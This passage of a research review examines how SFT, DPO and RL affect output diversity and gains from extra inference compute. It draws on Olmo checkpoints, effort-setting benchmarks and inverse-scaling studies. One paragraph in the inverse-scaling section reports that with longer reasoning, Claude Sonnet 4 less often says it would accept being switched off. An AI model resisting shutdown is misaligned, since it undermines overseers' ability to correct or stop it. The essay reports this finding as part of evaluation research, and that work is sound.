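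One explanation for this comes from the loss. Later passes assigned higher probability to the tokens the model had written, so when an answer is wrong, training can reduce the loss by shifting weight to earlier passes. Right answers push the other way, so the explanation also requires wrong answers to push harder. In another run, the reward could not change the gate, and the probability stayed near 0.29. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 25.8% to 74.6% in that run, compared with 41.8% in the run that collapsed. Several other settings also differed between the two runs, so not all of the gap comes from the gate.

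### Token limits after reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also kept the number of passes at four and varied the token limit, which gives a direct comparison of sequential scaling before and after training:

| AIME 2024 accuracy (%) at a limit of | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 31,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.8 | 14.0 | 32.3 | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| RLTT | 23.3 | 34.2 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
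| D-LoopOPD | 4.0 | 16.9 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 71.7 |

RLTT made the model much better at low token limits and worse at high ones. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 31,000 tokens added 29.8 points before training but 11.5 after RLTT. After D-LoopOPD, the same increase added 35.2 points, so post-training can also increase the gain from a higher limit.

The flattening most likely comes from the length limit during training, not the rewards for earlier passes. RLTT has to store probabilities for every pass, which takes so much memory that Wang and colleagues limited its training answers to 2,048 tokens. The other two methods in their comparison of passes, GRPO and D-LoopOPD, trained with answers of up to 31,744 tokens. Rewarding a model only when it finishes within 2,048 tokens strongly encourages short answers. Running RLTT with a longer limit, or GRPO with a shorter one, would show how much of the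 effect comes from length. Wang and colleagues didn't test the GRPO model at different token limits.

These experiments vary the number of passes before and after SFT and GRPO, but not DPO. Chen and colleagues use "preferences" to mean the model's own choices between tokens at greater depth, not human judgements, and they train with SFT. The standard DPO loss would also use probabilities from the last pass, so it would give earlier passes no direct training signal. If DPO made the model more confident after fewer passes, later passes would have less left to change. Testing one model at one to four passes before and after DPO, with the same token limit, would show whether that happens.

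## Open checkpoints compared stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models after each stage of post-training (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), so outsiders can test one line of models at every stage. The models went through these stages in the usual order, with as much data as a real release needs. But the comparison is less controlled than a laboratory experiment because each stage introduced new data as well as a new method.

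In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics and programming to summaries and stories. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

### Three lines of models from one base

The Think models reason at length. They went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty on about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct models went through the same three stages but answer without a chain of thought, and their SFT examples came from a wider range of models. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. They differ in what their rewards covered (mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture) and in how long they trained.

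To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues deleted the chain of thought and used a network to turn each remaining answer into a vector representing its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and a prompt's variety score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. The score is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. Because the chain of thought is deleted, a model that tries very different ideas before writing up the same solution gets a low score.

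| Change in variety, as % of the base model's | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of its variety. Instruct's SFT restored 24 points, and DPO then removed almost the same amount. SFT reduced variety in one case and increased it in the other, so the method alone can't determine the outcome.

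Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since text from two teachers is more uniform than text from many. That is plausible, but the starting points differed too. This also complicates the comparison of DPO, which had more variety left to remove in Instruct. The preference pairs also differed, and Ettinger and colleagues chose some of them to encourage concise answers. Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In Instruct, DPO removed 42% of the base model's variety on algebra problems from MATH but added 21% on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

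RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because it changed so little. The base model solved 56.0% of GSM8K problems with one answer, and the RL-Zero models solved between 49.8% and 61.0%. But one of the two models trained for longer scored 66.5% on HumanEval, up from the base model's 1.6%, without losing variety. Some of that gain probably came from formatting code so that the grader could run it, because a second count in the same paper puts the base model at 18%.

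### What the lost variety costs

Some loss of variety is desirable, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another and a better model gives fewer of them. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57 to 64% of the loss of variety remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval.

A majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 80.4%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Much of this difference is because the Think model had less room to improve. Voting also can't produce an answer that no sample contains, and each model had at least one right answer among its samples on only 94 to 97% of the problems.

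Models with similar accuracy make a fairer comparison. On algebra, RL-Zero-Math and the final Think model with its reasoning switched off both solve about 49% with one answer. Voting adds 15 points for the first and 7 for the second, which Karouzos and colleagues connect to the greater variety of RL-Zero-Math's correct answers. Their other results for these models, and for the base model, don't fit that explanation so well:

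| | One answer (%) | Vote of 16 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Variety among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, base model | 50.0 | 59.4 | 75.6 | 0.119 |
| Algebra, RL-Zero-Math | 49 | about 64 | 79.2 | 0.119 |
| Algebra, Think without reasoning | 48.6 | about 56 | 68.2 | 0.055 |
| Geometry, base model | 20.5 | 24.6 | 50.3 | 0.145 |
| Geometry, RL-Zero-Math | 23 | 27.3 | 57.6 | 0.135 |
| Geometry, Think without reasoning | 20 | 25.5 | 38.8 | 0.064 |

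On algebra, the base model's correct solutions are as varied as RL-Zero-Math's, yet the base model gains only 9.4 points from voting. On geometry, all three models gain about the same. This makes sense because voting counts only final answers, so two different solutions that both end in 12 are two votes for 12. The gain depends more on how the wrong answers are spread than on how varied the correct solutions are.

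Pass@16 follows variety more closely. Without reasoning, the Think model is 7 points behind the base model on algebra and 12 behind on geometry, although their accuracy with one answer is nearly the same. RL-Zero-Math is ahead of the base model on both sets, but 16 samples are too few to show whether the base model would catch up with more samples, as it usually did in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

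### Programming

Running a program against tests is a more reliable check, and Karouzos and colleagues report scores from such tests at several sample counts for every stage. The table also shows what share of the problems missed with one answer were solved with 16. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises.

| | HumanEval pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Misses recovered (%) | MBPP pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Misses recovered (%) |
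|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SFT | 63.4 | 96.3 | 90 | 32.3 | 54.8 | 33 |
| Instruct, DPO | 73.3 | 97.0 | 89 | 32.9 | 53.6 | 31 |
| Instruct, final | 81.2 | 98.2 | 90 | 37.8 | 53.2 | 25 |
| Think, SFT | 86.7 | 95.7 | 68 | 41.0 | 53.6 | 21 |
| Think, DPO | 86.5 | 95.1 | 64 | 40.6 | 52.8 | 21 |
| Think, final | 87.7 | 95.7 | 65 | 44.1 | 58.0 | 25 |

With one sample per problem, the final Instruct model scores 6.5 points below Think on HumanEval. It leads with 5 samples (96.2% to 95.0%), and with 16 it leads by 2.5 points, or four problems. Its lead at equal compute is probably larger, since it doesn't spend tokens on a chain of thought. But Instruct's SFT data also overlapped more with HumanEval, matching 30% of the test text compared with 22% for Think's.

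Karouzos and colleagues attribute the crossover to Think's more uniform answers. On HumanEval, however, Instruct's answers are more uniform by their main measure, which compares meaning (0.093 against 0.117 for Think). Think's correct programs are more uniform in structure (0.531 against 0.593 for Instruct), which is consistent with their explanation. Comparing meaning may be a poor way to measure uniformity in code, where two programs can do the same job in different ways.

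DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT hardly changed how much sampling helped on HumanEval, relative to the room left for improvement. For Instruct, the raw gain from 16 samples fell from 32.9 points to 17.0, but the share of single-sample misses recovered stayed at about 90%. On MBPP, reinforcement learning made sampling less useful for Instruct but more useful for Think, where it raised pass@1 by 3.5 points and pass@16 by 5.2.

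The choice of training problems may have helped Think. Before this stage, Ettinger and colleagues had the model answer each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. In the earlier GRPO experiments, coverage also held up better when training left out problems that the model already solved.

### Switching the reasoning off

Karouzos and colleagues also ran all three Think models with an empty thinking section, much as Ma and colleagues did in their NoThinking tests. Together with the normal thinking runs, these give two points on the sequential scaling curve at each stage. In CRUXEval, the model has to give the output of a short program.

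| Accuracy with / without reasoning (%) | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, algebra | 76.4 / 56.4 | 74.6 / 47.4 | 76.8 / 48.6 |
| MATH, geometry | 50 / 28 | 50 / 20 | 51 / 20 |
| GSM8K | 92 / 77 | 85 / 70 | 93 / 75 |
| HumanEval | 86.7 / 49.4 | 86.5 / 56.5 | 87.7 / 55.6 |
| MBPP | 41.0 / 24.0 | 40.6 / 26.2 | 44.1 / 23.9 |
| CRUXEval | 19.2 / 26.3 | 17.4 / 27.0 | 15.8 / 27.7 |

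The benefit of reasoning survived DPO and reinforcement learning on every set where it existed after SFT. It grew from 20 points to 28 on algebra and from 22 to 31 on geometry. Nearly all of this growth came from lower accuracy without reasoning, which doesn't help users. On HumanEval, the benefit shrank from 37 points to 32 because the model got better at answering without reasoning.

Two points can't show where a curve flattens or how accuracy changes between them. The Think models also never trained on an empty thinking section, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. As in the NoThinking tests, the models still reason in the "without reasoning" condition, but much less.

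Grading errors may also have lowered the scores. Ettinger and colleagues measured 95.1% for the final Think model on all of MATH, with the same temperature and token limit. Algebra is usually one of the easier subjects in MATH, so a score of 76.8% suggests that Karouzos and colleagues' grader marked many correct answers wrong. This would also explain why 16 samples raise the final Think model's score only to 78.8%, since resampling can't help if the grader rejects the answer every time. A similar problem could explain why the CRUXEval scores are lower with reasoning.

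With a perfect checker, sixteen direct answers scored 75.0% on algebra after SFT, nearly matching the 76.4% for one answer with reasoning. After reinforcement learning, they scored 68.2%, compared with 76.8% for one answer with reasoning. On GSM8K, sixteen direct answers scored slightly higher at every stage. Later training made parallel sampling a worse substitute for a long chain of reasoning on the algebra problems, but not on the easier GSM8K problems.

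Switching off reasoning did not restore variety in mathematics or code, but it restored most of it in summaries of Reddit posts. The final Think model's variety on those summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, while their quality fell. These figures, from Karouzos and colleagues, contradict their statement that switching off reasoning did not restore variety on any task.

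### The developers' own comparison

Ettinger and colleagues tested what each stage adds by leaving stages out. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, starting either straight after SFT or after DPO:

| Accuracy (%) | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
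| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
| All three | 74.1 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 |

Each stage raised the average, although reinforcement learning after DPO slightly lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. DPO was a better starting point for reinforcement learning than SFT alone. However, these are single runs, and the training prompts also differed because which prompts counted as too easy depended on the starting model.

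They also report that DPO raised pass@k on AIME, so it did more than help the model find the same solutions more reliably. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's pass@16 changed little after DPO, falling 0.6 points on algebra and rising 2.1 on geometry. AIME is harder and leaves more room for new solutions.

Olmo 3 Think was trained with a special kind of DPO, however, which pairs a strong model's answers with a weak one's and mostly teaches better reasoning. The theory of why preference training narrows outputs is about human raters who disagree, and Olmo 3 Think provides no evidence of what happens when a reasoning model learns from their preferences.

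The reinforcement learning stage comes closer to alignment, since about half of its prompts were for following instructions or general chat, and another language model scored the chat responses. Between DPO and the finished model, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 75.9% to 88.2%. AIME 2025 rose from 62.7% to 64.6%, and AIME 2024 fell from 74.6% to 71.6%. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, then, the model followed instructions much better with no consistent loss in mathematics. All of these scores used that one limit, so they don't show whether the model needed more or fewer tokens to reach them.

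### The same stages in Olmo 2

Olmo 2, the previous generation, offers a check on where variety disappears. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, drew ten responses per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage and had another model, Qwen2.5-3B, read them in sequence. If the responses are alike, the later ones become easy to predict. Their score is

$$D=C\times a_n,\qquad C=2^{-h}$$

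where $h$ is the average surprise of a response read by itself, in bits per byte of text, and $a_n$ is the surprise of the last response after reading all the others. The factor $C$ keeps random text from counting as varied. If $h$ is 1 and the last response still costs 0.9 bits per byte, the score is 0.45. If the earlier responses reduce that cost to 0.4, the score is 0.20.

| Variety score | Base model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
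|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 general requests | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for 76% of the total loss on the first set and 63% on the second, while reinforcement learning accounts for 5% or less. SFT was also the largest step for Olmo 3 Think, although the measure was different and the SFT data here didn't aim at long reasoning. The agreement doesn't extend to GRPO, because *mSFT* (2026) confirms that the two smaller models used PPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on these models, describes a switch to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter version.

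Khoriaty and colleagues measured only the first 100 tokens of each response and didn't score correctness. The prompts were mostly everyday requests with no single right answer. A model could lose this variety, for example by always opening in the same friendly style, and still try different methods on a mathematics problem. Running the Olmo 2 checkpoints on problems with checkable answers, at several sample counts, would show whether the steep loss of variety at SFT also reduces the gain from repeated sampling.

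## Finished models run at different thinking budgets

Companies usually put a commercial model through several stages of post-training before release. If the finished model still answers better when it thinks for longer, post-training hasn't removed the benefit of extra compute. One of the stages may have reduced that benefit, but outsiders can't measure the loss because they can't run the earlier versions.

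### Effort settings

Many commercial models let users choose how much the model thinks, with settings such as low, medium, high and max. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of abstract reasoning, runs some models at several settings. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026), which covers an xAI model, and its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which cover Anthropic models.

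| Accuracy (%) | Low | Medium | High | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, ARC-AGI-1 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.6, ARC-AGI-2 | 27.6 | 61.3 | 65.1 | 67.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | 62.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | did not finish |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-1 | not reported | not reported | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 | not reported | not reported | 88.3 | 90.4 |

Most of the gain comes between low and medium effort. On ARC-AGI-2, that step added 33.7 points for Grok 4.6, and the next two steps together added 5.8. Claude Opus 4.8 had also nearly levelled off by medium effort. Moving to high effort cost 15% more per task and added 0.4 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical.

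Claude Opus 5 solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so it had almost nothing left to gain. Grok 4.6 had more room to improve, but extra thinking stopped raising its score while it was still failing about one puzzle in eight.

Small gains at the top of these curves are also noisy. ARC Prize lists the result for each of 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a different set from the one in the table. At its highest setting, Grok 4.6 solved about nine puzzles it had failed at medium, and failed about six it had solved at medium.

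OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar pattern on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields. OpenAI reports that the model's best score is 53.6, 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that it leads by 11.4 points at medium effort. This implies a score of 51.9 at medium effort, so higher effort added only 1.7 points.

### More effort at a lower cost

An effort setting is an instruction to the model, and the amount of compute the model then uses can be surprising. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, and its score rewards a model for solving them in few actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports results for OpenAI's flagship model at six effort settings with two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider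 Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Effort | Standard: score (%) | Total cost ($) | Provider Adapter: score (%) | Total cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 49,791 | 96.7 | 23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | 38,166 | 98.0 | 21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 48,090 | 98.4 | 19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | 40,705 | 99.9 | 18,817 |
| Extra-high | 59.3 | 37,317 | 98.4 | 18,147 |
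| Max | 62.7 | 26,098 | 98.6 | 17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the score rises by 45 points from low to max without clearly levelling off. Max was also the cheapest setting, probably because a model that plans well needs fewer turns, and each turn costs money. A plot of score against cost would therefore make extra spending look harmful and obscure the large benefit of extra effort. It is harder to explain why the score halved between none and low.

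With the Provider Adapter, every setting scores between 96.7% and 99.9%, so scores have little room to rise with more thinking. The model and its post-training are the same for both curves, so the difference between them comes entirely from the harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, where retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history roughly tripled the score with a sixth of the output tokens.

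### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested three Claude models, three of OpenAI's o-series models and three open models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B). In the controlled tests, they asked each model for a specified amount of thinking. In the natural tests, they didn't mention length, drew five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

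One task hides a trivial question among distractions. For example, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended thinking, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was stable in the controlled tests and declined slightly in the natural ones, though it also produced less text than the other models. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural tests.

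As with s1's answers, comparing answers by their natural length can mislead, because a model may write more after a distractor has confused it. The controlled tests should reveal any harm from length itself, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not drop in them. The evidence that longer reasoning harms Claude Opus 4 is stronger, because its accuracy fell in both kinds of test.

Gema and colleagues found that o3 also made mistakes on a variant of the task that phrased trivial questions like famous paradoxes. One question, for example, described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there are. In the controlled tests, o3 did better when they added more distractors. They suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 was less likely to apply the well-known solution.

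The other task is to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse in the controlled tests, while Qwen3-32B improved. Showing the models 8 or 16 example students with their real grades removed the effect in nearly all the models.

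Gema and colleagues chose tasks that would expose these failures, so their results don't show that long reasoning is harmful in general. On ordinary arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer.

Longer thinking can also change a model's answers on safety tests. When asked whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with much more. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. A safety test at one thinking budget may therefore not show how a model behaves at another.

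It is unclear whether the models of 2026 still fail on these tasks. The closest evidence is a second-hand report in *Claude Opus 5 benchmarks explained*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio. According to the post, Claude Opus 5 scored highest on a coding benchmark in Anthropic's own tests at medium effort, at about 53%, and did worse at higher settings. If Anthropic's figures confirm this, extra thinking can make a newer model less accurate on a practical task that wasn't designed to produce that effect.

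### Questions of fact

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. On FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and nothing more at high. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smaller budget often cut its reasoning off.

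Wrong answers often became more common with longer thinking. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, the share of SimpleQA questions it got wrong rose by more than 15 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the share rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Errors can rise like this without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions and gets half of those right. If longer thinking leads it to answer 60% and get a third of them right, its accuracy stays at 20% while its errors rise from 20% to 40% of all questions.

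In two models, longer thinking reduced errors mostly because the models declined to answer more often. Post-training probably affects how readily a model declines to answer, but Zhao and colleagues don't test this. They also leave to future work the question of why longer thinking changes this tendency.

They also prove a limit on what thinking can achieve when the answer is an arbitrary fact, such as an obscure person's birthday. If there are $m$ equally likely answers and the trained model holds $I$ bits of information about the right one, then however long it thinks and however many samples it draws,

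$$\Pr[\text{wrong or no answer}]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 m}$$

A birthday has 365 possible values, so $\log_2 m$ is about 8.5. With 3 bits of information, accuracy can't exceed 47%. With none, the formula allows up to 12%, although guessing would succeed only 0.3% of the time, so the limit is loose. The limit also doesn't prove the curve is flat, because a model might hold a fact and need time to recall it. The flat curves in the experiments suggest this is uncommon.

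In one test, GPT-5 mini gained accuracy from more thinking only when it had a search tool. With the tool, its accuracy on a set of hard search questions rose from 41.2% to 53.0%, and wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by over 10 points. The model could use extra compute when it could look up missing information, so a flat accuracy curve on factual questions is poor evidence that post-training has damaged a model's ability to use it.

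### Open-ended questions

Parallel scaling needs samples that differ, and small instruction-tuned models may not produce them when asked for advice or an explanation. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) adapt majority voting to such answers. They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, group similar vectors, and return the most central answer in the largest group.

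With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 32 samples raised accuracy on 200 MATH-500 problems from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended prompts, 64 samples raised the average quality score by 0.24 on a ten-point scale, with another language model as the judge. Two other small models showed the same contrast between mathematics and open-ended text.

For half of the open-ended prompts, at least 97% of the instruction-tuned model's samples fell into one group of similar answers, compared with 38% for its base model. The gap is large, even though the comparison isn't quite like for like and the measure counts answers as alike if they share a template but differ in substance. The paper gives eight samples per prompt for both models, but eight samples can't produce a median of 97%, so that figure probably comes from the 64 samples in the main experiment.

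Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the answers more varied but lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17. The base model's varied answers were even worse, though Ahmed and Elafifi note that it ran without a chat format, which may have lowered its scores. They attribute voting's small benefit to the similarity of the samples. The voting rule may also limit the benefit, because it returns the most typical answer, which need not be the best advice. Best-of-N with a good reward model could gain more from the same samples, but they didn't test it.

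The post-trained model's samples were therefore varied enough for voting to help in mathematics but not in open-ended writing. This fits the loss of variety after SFT and DPO in the Olmo models, but comparing only a base model with a finished one can't show which training stage reduced the variety.

### Whether a curve can reveal the training method

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the best way to use inference compute depends on the model's training. They generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models and sorted the six reasoning models into two groups. "Short-horizon" models do at least as well with short chains of thought as with long ones, on both easy and hard problems. "Long-horizon" models do better with short chains on easy problems and long chains on hard ones. The paper attributes short horizons to GRPO and similar methods, citing GRPO's length bias. It says Qwen3 has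 a long horizon because its developers used GSPO, a related method that works with the probability of a whole answer instead of each token.

The groups rest on very small differences. DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter distillation counts as long-horizon because long chains were right 34% of the time on hard problems and short ones 33%. QwQ-32B counts as short-horizon on the strength of a tie at 58%. Pooling the paper's results on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 gives a better test, because it compares ways of choosing among eight answers to the same problem:

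| Accuracy on 60 AIME problems (%) | Group | Majority vote | First to finish | Last to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | short | 81.7 | 78.3 | 60.0 |
| QwQ-32B | short | 81.7 | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| DAPO-32B | short | 50.0 | 45.0 | 41.7 |
| R1 distillation, 32B | long | 70.0 | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | long | 81.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | long | 85.0 | 40.0 | 78.3 |

The R1 distillation behaves much like DeepSeek-R1. Both lose about 20 points when their longest answers determine the result, and little when their shortest do. The distillation was trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's text, with no GRPO of its own, so a model can acquire this pattern from examples. Only Qwen3-32B does badly with its shortest answers.

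DAPO-32B's results also complicate the length-bias explanation. The model was trained with DAPO, an algorithm meant to correct GRPO's length bias, but on easy problems it was right in 80% of short chains and 54% of long ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the correction does little. It is equally possible that the bias never caused the pattern, since two models without long-reasoning training also did better with short chains.

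Their practical advice depends less on this explanation. They recommend a majority vote over many samples for every model when compute is plentiful. When compute is limited, they recommend a single greedy answer for long-horizon models, and for the others they suggest starting many answers at once and keeping the first to finish. They found no benefit from beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones.

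Keeping the first answer to finish may save less compute than it appears to. The reported averages for Qwen3-32B are 3,500 sequential tokens and 3,900 tokens in total. Eight answers running side by side for 3,500 tokens each would generate about 28,000, so the reported total seems to leave out most of the abandoned text. The method saves waiting time, but a user who pays for every token would save much less money than that total suggests.

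Any comparison between developers faces the same obstacles. Their models differ in pretraining, size, examples and rewards as well as in the training algorithm. Test conditions can differ too. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, allowed DeepSeek-R1 up to 32,000 tokens per answer and gpt-oss-120b up to 8,000. Effort settings have no common unit, so "high" at one company may mean less thinking than "medium" at another. Companies often don't publish which methods they used. When Ord compared two Claude models, he had to assume which earlier model the later one started from.

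Even a full account of a finished model's training wouldn't show whether the gains from longer thinking survived it. A model that now gains 10 points from thinking longer might have gained 20 before DPO and lost half of that, or gained 2 before GRPO, which added the other 8.
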